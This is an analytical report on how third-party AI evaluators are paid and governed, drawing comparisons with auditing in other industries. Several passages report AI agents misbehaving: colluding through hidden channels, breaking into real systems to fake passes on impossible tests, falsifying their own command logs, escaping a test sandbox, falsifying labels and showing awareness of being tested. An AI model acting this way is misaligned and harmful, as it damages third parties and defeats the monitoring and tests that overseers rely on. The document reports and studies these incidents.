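Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors did become much more truthful when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who spends months inside an AI company may form stronger ties.

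The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it doesn't show that central payment would work alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Auditors who need plants to choose them still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if engineers sometimes check their work, and auditors whom nobody checks can accept a higher fee without changing how they report. There is weaker evidence that two of the parts had effects of their own. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, and auditors at plants under the old system were more accurate when the engineers had recently checked their work.

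I would expect the direction of these results to hold for AI, but not their size.

The pollution audits involved 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants, and everyone agreed on how to measure a pollutant. With six AI developers and a few capable evaluators, random assignment would soon repeat the same pairs, so an evaluator would still have a reason to stay on good terms with each company. Repeating the tests would require a second team with the same access. Two competent teams might also honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and paying them to agree could encourage them to copy each other.

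A fixed fee from a central fund would be easier to adopt. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, and these longer assignments would suit frontier developers. But honest reports would probably change developers' behaviour less if nobody had the power to act on them as Gujarat's regulator did.

### Factory audits and who pays for them

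Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors counted violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The brand paid for some of the audits, and the factory or an intermediary paid for the others.

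The researchers compared audits of the same factory and found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or intermediary paid, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. Auditors also reported 4% fewer violations when their team included someone who had inspected the factory before.

Nobody in this study assigned payment at random or rechecked the factories, so some of the difference could reflect real improvements in conditions. That is less likely because brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they didn't base the decision on a factory's record.

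The effect is far smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because the brand still had so much control. The brand nearly always chose which factories to audit, and the auditing company presumably wanted more work from it, so a factory that paid for its audit had limited power over the auditor. If the same is true of AI, letting developers pay may do only modest harm as long as a government or a large customer chooses the evaluator and reads the full report. No one has an obvious equivalent of the brand's role for the developers in the White House accord.

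Training mattered about as much as payment. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses found, on average, one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. An unpaid evaluator could therefore miss more than a paid one with better skills.

Counting violations also misses some of the ways that audit reports are softened. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that they had been asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. An AI evaluator that writes both a private and a public report could face similar requests. Auditing against a respected standard doesn't remove the problem either. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 under SA8000, a labour standard created by a nonprofit. Weeks later, the building caught fire and hundreds of people died, some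 of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

### Competition among testers

If developers can choose their evaluators, having more evaluators gives them more chances to find a lenient one. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem in 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car, and most garages also hoped to sell them repairs.

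Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this small increase is a larger share of the cars that should fail. Bennett and colleagues calculate that one more competitor would lead a garage to pass about one in every hundred such cars. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect, and new garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

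Competition had no clear effect on the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. It also had little effect on cars from 2001 onwards, for which stricter rules made a common form of cheating harder. These patterns strongly suggest that garages were passing cars to keep customers.

The result for newer cars suggests that competition among AI evaluators does less damage when a test is hard to manipulate. A standard benchmark that others can rerun is safer to leave to competing firms than a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The result for new garages is a reason to watch new AI auditing firms that need their first clients.

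We can infer little about AI from the size of the effect, because an evaluator that loses one frontier developer could lose a large share of its income, whereas a garage loses very little when one driver leaves. However, journalists and researchers follow frontier models far more closely than emissions tests, which may raise the chance of exposure.

Competition can also discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes a study in which companies that broke the rules later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only when they faced competitive pressure. Both findings can be true because customers want different things. People who learn that a company sells dangerous products may buy elsewhere, but a driver whose dirty car passes its test has reason to return to the same tester. A developer that wants a clean report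 to show the public has a similar reason to return to a lenient evaluator.

Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that even markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. AI evaluators today tend to specialise, and many of their staff care strongly about the risks, so both conditions may partly hold. Specialisation would offer less protection if a dozen firms started selling the same accredited audit.

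### Do nonprofit and public inspectors behave differently?

Direct comparisons between for-profit and nonprofit inspectors are hard to find, but the New York study contains a partial one. It included 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and many of these facilities belonged to city governments, universities and utilities. Their pass rate was about 4.3 percentage points lower than that of garages open to the public, after adjusting for the type, age and mileage of the vehicles, and nearby competitors didn't make them more lenient.

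This is weak evidence for nonprofits, though. The telephone company Verizon ran about a fifth of these facilities, and all the facilities were testing their operators' own vehicles, so they weren't independent in the usual sense. They had no outside customers to lose, and their operators had a reason to find faults in vehicles they would keep using.

Nonprofits can also report dishonestly when they compete for something other than profit. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research by Jason Snyder, a co-author, which found that nonprofit liver-transplant centres facing competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list, sometimes by admitting them to intensive care unnecessarily. The centres wanted scarce organs, much as a nonprofit evaluator wants scarce access to unreleased models.

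### Arthur Andersen and the credit-rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $9 billion. Under the simple model, even if an honest audit was certain to lose Andersen the client, protecting Enron made sense only if the chance of exposure was below about 1%.

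One explanation is that the people who make these decisions have different stakes from the firm as a whole. The partners in charge of Enron's audit had a lot to lose if Enron left, but tens of thousands of their colleagues suffered when the audit's failures were exposed. A small AI evaluator, whose director knows every client, is less likely to have this problem than a large accounting firm that opens an AI practice.

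Andersen's end shows that a firm can suffer a huge penalty through lost reputation and legal action. Clients left in large numbers after the firm admitted that staff had destroyed Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies in 2002. Little of the firm remained when the Supreme Court overturned its criminal conviction in 2005. The threat of such a penalty evidently did not prevent the failure.

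Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-based securities that later failed. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of how payment may have affected ratings. In one, staff at an agency who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and an agency that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite another study that found ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market.

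Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to do more to keep reports accurate where there are only a few auditors, but warn that without oversight, even very concentrated US markets have failed to keep reporting reliable. AI evaluation has few evaluators and few clients. A well-known evaluator has a valuable reputation to protect, but because it has so few possible clients, each developer has more power over it than a typical company has over its accountant.

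Legal liability can make a false report more expensive for an auditor, since investors who rely on misleading accounts can sue. Someone harmed by an AI model would probably find it harder to show that they had relied on an evaluator's report. Penalties can also take years. In 2015, the rating agency S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings from before the 2008 financial crisis, and it remains one of the largest agencies. A young evaluator that isn't sure it will survive the next two years has less reason to fear a lawsuit that might come seven years from now.

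## What commercial evaluators do and how they are funded

A young evaluator's survival over the next two years depends mostly on what it can sell. Only a few frontier developers exist to buy tests, so commercial evaluators also sell software and services to the many companies that use AI. The two lines of business support each other, because a firm that tests unreleased models learns early how they fail and can tell other customers that the developers trust it.

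### From contract to product

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts that outside testers sign. The contracts call the tester a supplier and treat whatever it finds in an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. The tester may use its findings in non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first approve the publication in writing. OpenAI describes this review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers every tester money or free use of its models, though some decline, and the compensation never depends on the results.

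Testing periods can be very short. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41–51% of samples also included a remark that Astra might be in a test. Apollo could have emphasized the drop in falsification to please its client, but it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given the model's awareness of possible testing and the short testing period.

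The evaluator reports its findings to the developer, which usually publishes a summary in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Some evaluators also publish their own longer report after the developer approves it.

After an evaluation, the developer may or may not return to the same firm with its next model. Apollo Research lists 18 releases since August 2024, of which 13 are from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and one each from Google DeepMind and Meta. The list doesn't include payments, but Apollo would clearly lose much of its testing work if OpenAI stopped using it.

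Many evaluators also turn their methods into products. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents for companies that use them. One part follows an agent in real time and can block an action or steer the agent back to its task. Another collects current and past activity so that engineers can work out what went wrong. Watcher's customers are security teams and engineers, most of whom will never commission a test of a frontier model.

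### Apollo Research's conversion

Apollo started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that lets a new project operate under its legal status. Donors funded much of its early work. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for general support after an earlier grant in June 2023.

Apollo was already asking developers for money before it became a company. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the conversion, states that it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. Its reasoning is that evaluation should grow into an established industry, and that evaluators need fair pay until better arrangements exist. The policy has four rules:

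- Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in a developer can't work on that developer's evaluation.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules prevent a developer from paying more for a good result or buying a stake in its evaluator. They don't remove the incentive in the previous section's simple model, because Apollo still hopes to be paid another fixed fee next year.

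Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. Apollo already charged for its work before the conversion, which added owners, investors and a product to sell.

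A charity can't give its research to a company with private owners. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company paid the nonprofit that amount. An outside valuation is much better than letting the founders set the price, although Apollo chose the valuer and hasn't published the figure. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its original mission, perhaps by supporting other evaluators or research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its future was still undecided in January. Apollo says it had told foundations that it might convert, and had raised the idea publicly in 2023.

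The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, with nine other investors. Apollo didn't disclose the amount but said the money was for building products. Donors would continue to fund part of its governance work and some of its research.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors". They must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The other directors could outvote mission directors by two to one now, and by four to two on a board of six, unless mission directors have a veto, which Apollo has not announced. Mission directors could still ask difficult questions, or embarrass the company by resigning publicly.

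Apollo's product team is only partly separate from its research, although Apollo also described the two as separate. The monitoring team has a research group and a product group that deliberately inform each other's work, and the staff list on Apollo's website puts the chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under "Monitoring & Product" as well as leadership. A small firm could hardly avoid some overlap, but the person responsible for selling Watcher also runs the organisation that evaluates potential customers' models.

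### Security testers and smaller firms

Apollo specialises in deception and sabotage. Several larger commercial evaluators come from computer security, where companies have long paid outsiders to attack their systems.

Irregular, an Israeli firm, builds simulated networks where developers can test how well a model carries out cyberattacks. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports "millions in annual revenue" and plans for defensive products. By September 2026, the firm had 50 employees and was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, though the round was not yet final, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026).

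Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. It runs Arena, a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people try to make AI models misbehave. Their attacks help train the company's two products: Shade, which attacks a customer's AI system automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while the system is running. The company has more than 20 customers, according to its funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026).

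Alice, formerly ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet and now uses that archive to test models. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reports that Alice works with developers including Anthropic, Google and Cohere, and that other companies use it to look for data leaks in AI systems they have already deployed.

Luthien, a much smaller PBC, is building products for the growing market in coding agents. Like Apollo, it began as a nonprofit. Its founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company, so the company had nothing to buy from the nonprofit.

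| Firm | Known funding | What it tests | What else it offers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | First round in January 2026, amount undisclosed; earlier grants | Deception, sabotage, awareness of being tested | Watcher | Apollo Research |
| Irregular | $80 million in 2025; a new round under way in September 2026 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Defensive tools, help with training models | Globes |
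| Gray Swan | $40 million in May 2026 | Resistance to attack | Cygnal and Shade | Link |
| Alice | $140 million in August 2026, $280 million in total | Resistance to malicious prompts, unintended behaviour | Testing and policy controls for companies that use AI | Dina |
| Luthien | Earlier grants; a place in a start-up accelerator | Mainly a product company | Products for coding agents | Luthien |

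Apollo has the clearest record in developers' 2026 model reports. Its entries that year cover five OpenAI models, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though it declined to assess Opus 4.6 formally. Link counts 11 recent system cards that cite Gray Swan, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The OpenAI system cards that Irregular mentions are from 2025, but Anthropic used Irregular's test environment for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. Alice's chief executive wouldn't say which models the firm had tested, citing confidentiality.

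### Testing the case for profit

In *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay that accompanied Apollo's conversion, Hobbhahn (2026) argues that some products can make a profit and also make much more capable AI systems safer. For this to work, he thinks, future systems must resemble today's closely enough for current methods to carry over, and the problems that ordinary customers pay to solve must overlap with the dangerous ones. For example, a company might buy a monitor to stop agents from leaking its secrets, and a similar monitor might later catch an agent that is working against its developer.

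He doesn't expect purely commercial firms to do this well enough unprompted. They would respond to failures customers had already seen, but catastrophes have to be prevented before they happen. He would therefore like people who care about extreme risks to start companies early and set the market's standards.

Investors can generally provide more capital than donors. Alice's latest round was more than 60 times the size of Apollo's grant from Open Philanthropy. Donors can still provide substantial sums, though. The nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. That isn't far below Gray Swan's $40 million round. Investors expect a return, so their money tends to go towards work that will earn one. Apollo raised its first round for products, and Gray Swan plans to spend part of its round on sales. Neither company's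 announcement shows how much of the money, if any, will pay for additional tests of frontier models.

Evaluators could need more capital as they automate their work. Hobbhahn predicted that an organisation could spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. Few donors could support several organisations at that level. He still wants philanthropists to fund automated work that mainly produces research, and investors to fund the work that has customers.

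Unlike nonprofits, companies can offer employees shares, which ought to help with hiring. Irregular's growth to 50 people is consistent with that, as is Apollo's plan to expand its San Francisco office from three people to more than ten by the end of 2026. But growth doesn't show that these firms attract better evaluators than nonprofits do. Shares also create a conflict of interest, because an employee who owns part of the evaluator benefits when it keeps its clients. Apollo's recusal rule doesn't address this conflict, since it covers financial interests in the developer, not in the evaluator.

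Hobbhahn thinks venture capital moves faster than philanthropy, though he says this is a guess. Luthien is one example. It had joined an accelerator that accepts only for-profit companies while it was still waiting for the American tax authority to decide whether donations to its nonprofit would be tax-deductible. Faster funding helps a team hire people and buy computing power, but it wouldn't by itself have given Apollo more than three days with Astra. An evaluator needs the developer's agreement to get more time, as in Apollo's embedded pilot at OpenAI.

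Customer feedback helps commercial evaluators improve some products more than others. A company soon notices if a monitor keeps interrupting its engineers or lets an agent delete a database, and its complaints will help the evaluator improve the product. A developer that buys a test for hidden goals can give much less useful feedback, because it may not learn for years whether the test could have caught a model that was hiding something.

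Irregular's experience in 2026 shows that the market can respond weakly even to a visible failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, Claude models meant to attack a simulation in Irregular's test environment reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither noticed the open connection. OpenAI, Meta and Google later disclosed incidents involving the same firm.

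Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes, in *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), that the firm had lost no clients over this and that its relations with developers had become stronger. Globes reported the $1.5 billion valuation a day later. The clients may have had good reasons to stay. Anthropic accepted part of the blame, promised stricter checks on its vendors, and may have had few alternatives. Still, losing customers is the main penalty a market can impose for poor work, and Irregular apparently avoided it. The problem also affects government evaluators, since OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes Irregular's incident alongside the one at the UK AI Security Institute.

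Commercial firms seem better placed to reach companies beyond the largest developers. Gray Swan has built its protection into the data platform Snowflake, where other businesses can adopt it without hiring an AI safety researcher. A nonprofit could publish the same method and wait years for someone to turn it into something a hospital or bank can use. A firm with more customers should also find it easier to report frankly.

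These firms use their work for developers to win other customers. Gray Swan's announcement says that "every major frontier lab" trusts the firm, but it names only three. One of Gray Swan's investors writes in Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that the product and the work for developers "are the same work". Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* praises the firm's "unprecedented access" to developers. A firm that lost a developer as a client could therefore lose the endorsement as well as the fee.

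In the previous section's example, softening a report was profitable for an evaluator with twelve other clients only if the chance of exposure was below 3%. Suppose losing the developer would also cost the firm $3 million a year in profits from customers who relied on the endorsement. The expected loss from a frank report then rises from $4 million to $10 million, and the threshold rises to about 8%. That is still below the 13% for an evaluator with three other clients, so having more clients still weakens the incentive to soften reports, but by less than the number of clients suggests.

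### Drift, investors and conflicts of interest

Hobbhahn also criticizes the commercial model. He worries about "getting pulled sideways", and gives the example of a firm that sells safety tests to developers, then finds that they will pay more for capability tests or for environments for training their models. A firm that builds a safety monitor might likewise find a better market in measuring how well agents perform. Each step can seem reasonable because the extra income might pay for more safety work. He admits that he is personally concerned about this kind of motivated reasoning.

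He thinks the pressure to find customers does more harm than good for some work. He would leave most theoretical research and AI governance to nonprofits, or to small teams that a larger organisation shields from the need to make a profit. He also suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration before a team chooses its legal form. Their money would then become a donation or an investment, depending on whether the research could support a product.

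The firms' conduct so far is mixed evidence of commercial drift. In May 2026, Apollo Research said that evaluations had become its second priority, behind research into how scheming arises, because tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. That moved it towards work with fewer obvious buyers, the opposite of commercial drift. Watcher is more ambiguous because it covers both possible scheming and everyday failures, such as agents leaking secrets or exceeding their instructions, and customers will probably care more about the everyday failures. Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is where commercial and safety goals are most likely to align, but says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

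Nevo of Irregular says the firm now helps developers train their models to be safer. That may be useful, but a firm that helps train a model has an interest in finding that the training succeeded.

Large investments can add to the pressure to expand. If investors pay ten times a company's yearly revenue, a valuation of $1.5 billion would require revenue of $150 million, or $25 million a year from each of the six developers in the White House accord. If developers won't pay that much for tests, Irregular would have to sell other services or find many more customers. Investors can also gain a say in what an evaluator does. The firm that led Alice's latest round received a seat on Alice's board, and Dina notes that another investor, the security company SentinelOne, sells to the same buyers as Alice.

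Luthien's founders have tried to limit investors' influence by giving their own shares seven times the usual voting power. If all the other shares carry one vote each, the founders will keep a majority until they own less than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission only as long as the founders do, and they too can fall into motivated reasoning. Luthien's charter also allows an outside body to elect a director who would guard the mission, but the company has postponed the appointment without setting a date.

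Selling products to the developers a firm evaluates creates a more direct conflict. Apollo wants its first product customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which could include the developers whose models it tests. Its published conflict rules forbid other grants and investments from these developers but don't mention product sales. If OpenAI bought Watcher, Apollo might later have to judge safeguards that included its own software. Apollo could leave that part of the assessment to another evaluator, or refuse to sell to any developer it evaluates. Refusing would be safer, but it would rule out some of the customers whose agents most need monitoring.

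Gray Swan already sells both tests and protection, and it also has a personal tie to a client, OpenAI. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the committee that oversees the safety of its models. Both organisations had good reason to want him, since he is a leading researcher on attacks against AI systems, but the tie makes it harder for an outsider to treat Gray Swan's tests of OpenAI's models as independent.

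Apollo's public findings did not obviously become gentler after its conversion. In May 2025, it reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Sixteen days after announcing the conversion, it declined to give Claude Opus 4.6 a formal assessment, and in May 2026 it reported that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of test awareness it had yet observed. This comparison is weak evidence because the models differed and developers may have reviewed the text. It also can't isolate the effect of fees, because Apollo was requesting them before it had any shareholders.

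## What nonprofit evaluators do and how they are funded

Fees also influence which work gets done. A developer will pay to learn whether its next model is safe to release, but has little reason to pay for research its competitors can use for free, or for a public comparison in which it might come last. That work depends mostly on donors and governments. METR, the best-known nonprofit evaluator, does a lot of it.

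### Work that clients don't buy

Measurement research is hard to sell because its results are most useful when everyone has them. METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Once METR publishes these estimates, any developer, regulator or journalist can use them, so none has much reason to pay for them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists several more projects of this kind. One examined how much the time estimates depend on METR's modelling assumptions, a question that a firm selling those estimates might prefer not to investigate. Others studied whether models can control what appears in their written reasoning, and how much AI has automated AI research. METR also released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of tests, for use by others, including at least one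 government body.

Developers may want to know how they compare with their competitors, but few would pay to publish unflattering results. METR's Frontier Risk Report plotted incidents from several companies' agents on one chart, by how far each agent overstepped its instructions and how deceptively it acted.

Incident investigations and reviews of a developer's safety argument are less clear cases. A developer might gladly pay for either because an outsider's approval is valuable, but it has much less reason to do so if the evaluator will publish whatever it finds.

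### Who pays METR

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says its first large-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. It also thanks foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool gifts from many donors. The list doesn't include amounts, so an outsider can't tell whether METR could survive losing its largest donor.

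METR now refuses any gift that a frontier developer's employee makes or directs. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The one-half limit was a weak safeguard, because few organisations could easily lose even a fifth of their income.

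The European AI Office pays METR, under a small contract, to help with methods of assessing whether humans could lose control of AI systems. Because the office is a regulator, it presumably wants accurate findings.

Free use of developers' models is the main exception to METR's refusal of payment. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits in six days while investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and couldn't have done the job without them. But several developers also give METR free access for research when it isn't evaluating them, which is closer to a gift. METR would have less to lose by offending a developer if donors paid for the computing power it uses in its general research.

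### From informal pilots to published reviews

In 2024, METR said that none of its work had been an audit. It had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude but described these tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. Under its confidentiality agreements, it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, for example, the testers couldn't train the model further on particular tasks and never saw the final version. METR said its priority was to develop methods that others could use, whether or not it became an auditor itself.

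METR's later work fits the definition of an audit much better. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages and began looking together for ways to cheat.

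On 28 July, METR proposed a process for investigating incidents like this one. Companies would systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and, as The Decoder reported, ideally let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases. The next day, OpenAI and METR agreed terms for an investigation.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, because they pointed out gaps in the evidence and OpenAI invited them back and provided more data.

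At first, the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the last visit, the team received almost 1,200, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In total, it examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the unreleased model behind roughly 95% of the agents in the attack.

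The team concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR found that they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could fake a pass on impossible tasks. Hiding the solutions better therefore wouldn't have removed their main reason for breaking in. METR also found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts, which is a concern for anyone who monitors agents by reading such records.

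Three people could not have read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. These analysis agents made errors that took the team a while to notice, and they often accepted the attackers' view of events. In one case, an analysis agent did not say explicitly that an attacker had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR didn't catch the analysis agents lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. Repeating the analysis with another company's model would be a good check, if OpenAI allowed it.

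METR refused payment but did not control the scope of the investigation. It agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, six of which resembled questions METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR answered that it had, because impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether its planned fixes would work.

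OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than 100. METR says the public version points out every other redaction that was important to METR's conclusions.

METR also admits that its dependence on access influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The team knew that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It stands by its conclusions. One would expect this pressure on an evaluator that risks losing access instead of fees, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it.

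### Reviewing Anthropic's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes one about misalignment, which means that a model has aims its developer didn't intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Anthropic also included a review by Claude, its own model. An outside reviewer has to work out which of the eight claims matter most and whether the evidence supports them.

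Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but they based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

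METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but the reason matters most. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, the reassurance lasts only until more capable models arrive.

METR described this review as relatively lightweight, since it was based entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions, but the reviewers knew about the veto while writing.

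METR has published other findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, so the criticism apparently had some effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on extensive confidential data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

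METR can evidently criticise a company in public while depending on it for access. Nobody knows whether its criticism would have been harsher without that dependence.

### AVERI, a nonprofit that doesn't audit

A nonprofit can also help create an auditing industry without joining it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) studies what audits of frontier developers should involve and promotes policies that would encourage them. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, does not want the institute to conduct audits itself. He expects accounting firms, testing companies or start-ups to do that, and thinks that insurers, investors and large customers may demand audits even where the law does not require them.

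AVERI's role protects it from some of METR's problems. It doesn't assess unreleased models, so a developer has less power to punish it by withholding access. It also doesn't sell audits, so it has less reason than an auditing firm to write standards that suit its own services.

Its funders do have interests, though. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. Its funders included:

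- Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and the Good Forever Foundation
- Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC)
- Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, who also supports METR
- Craig Falls

Brundage says AIUC values audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it is writing. AIUC would therefore benefit if AVERI persuaded more companies to buy audits.

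AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. METR would refuse such donations from current employees. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Their donations are less of a problem for AVERI because it doesn't judge individual companies, but its proposals could still help or hurt the donors' employers.

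### When OpenAI was the client

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that worked with METR on a programming benchmark, has had OpenAI as a client. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, which it owned, and had access to most of their solutions.

Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's support for FrontierMath until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the project, so they could not consider this when deciding whether to take part.

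Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around when OpenAI announced o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

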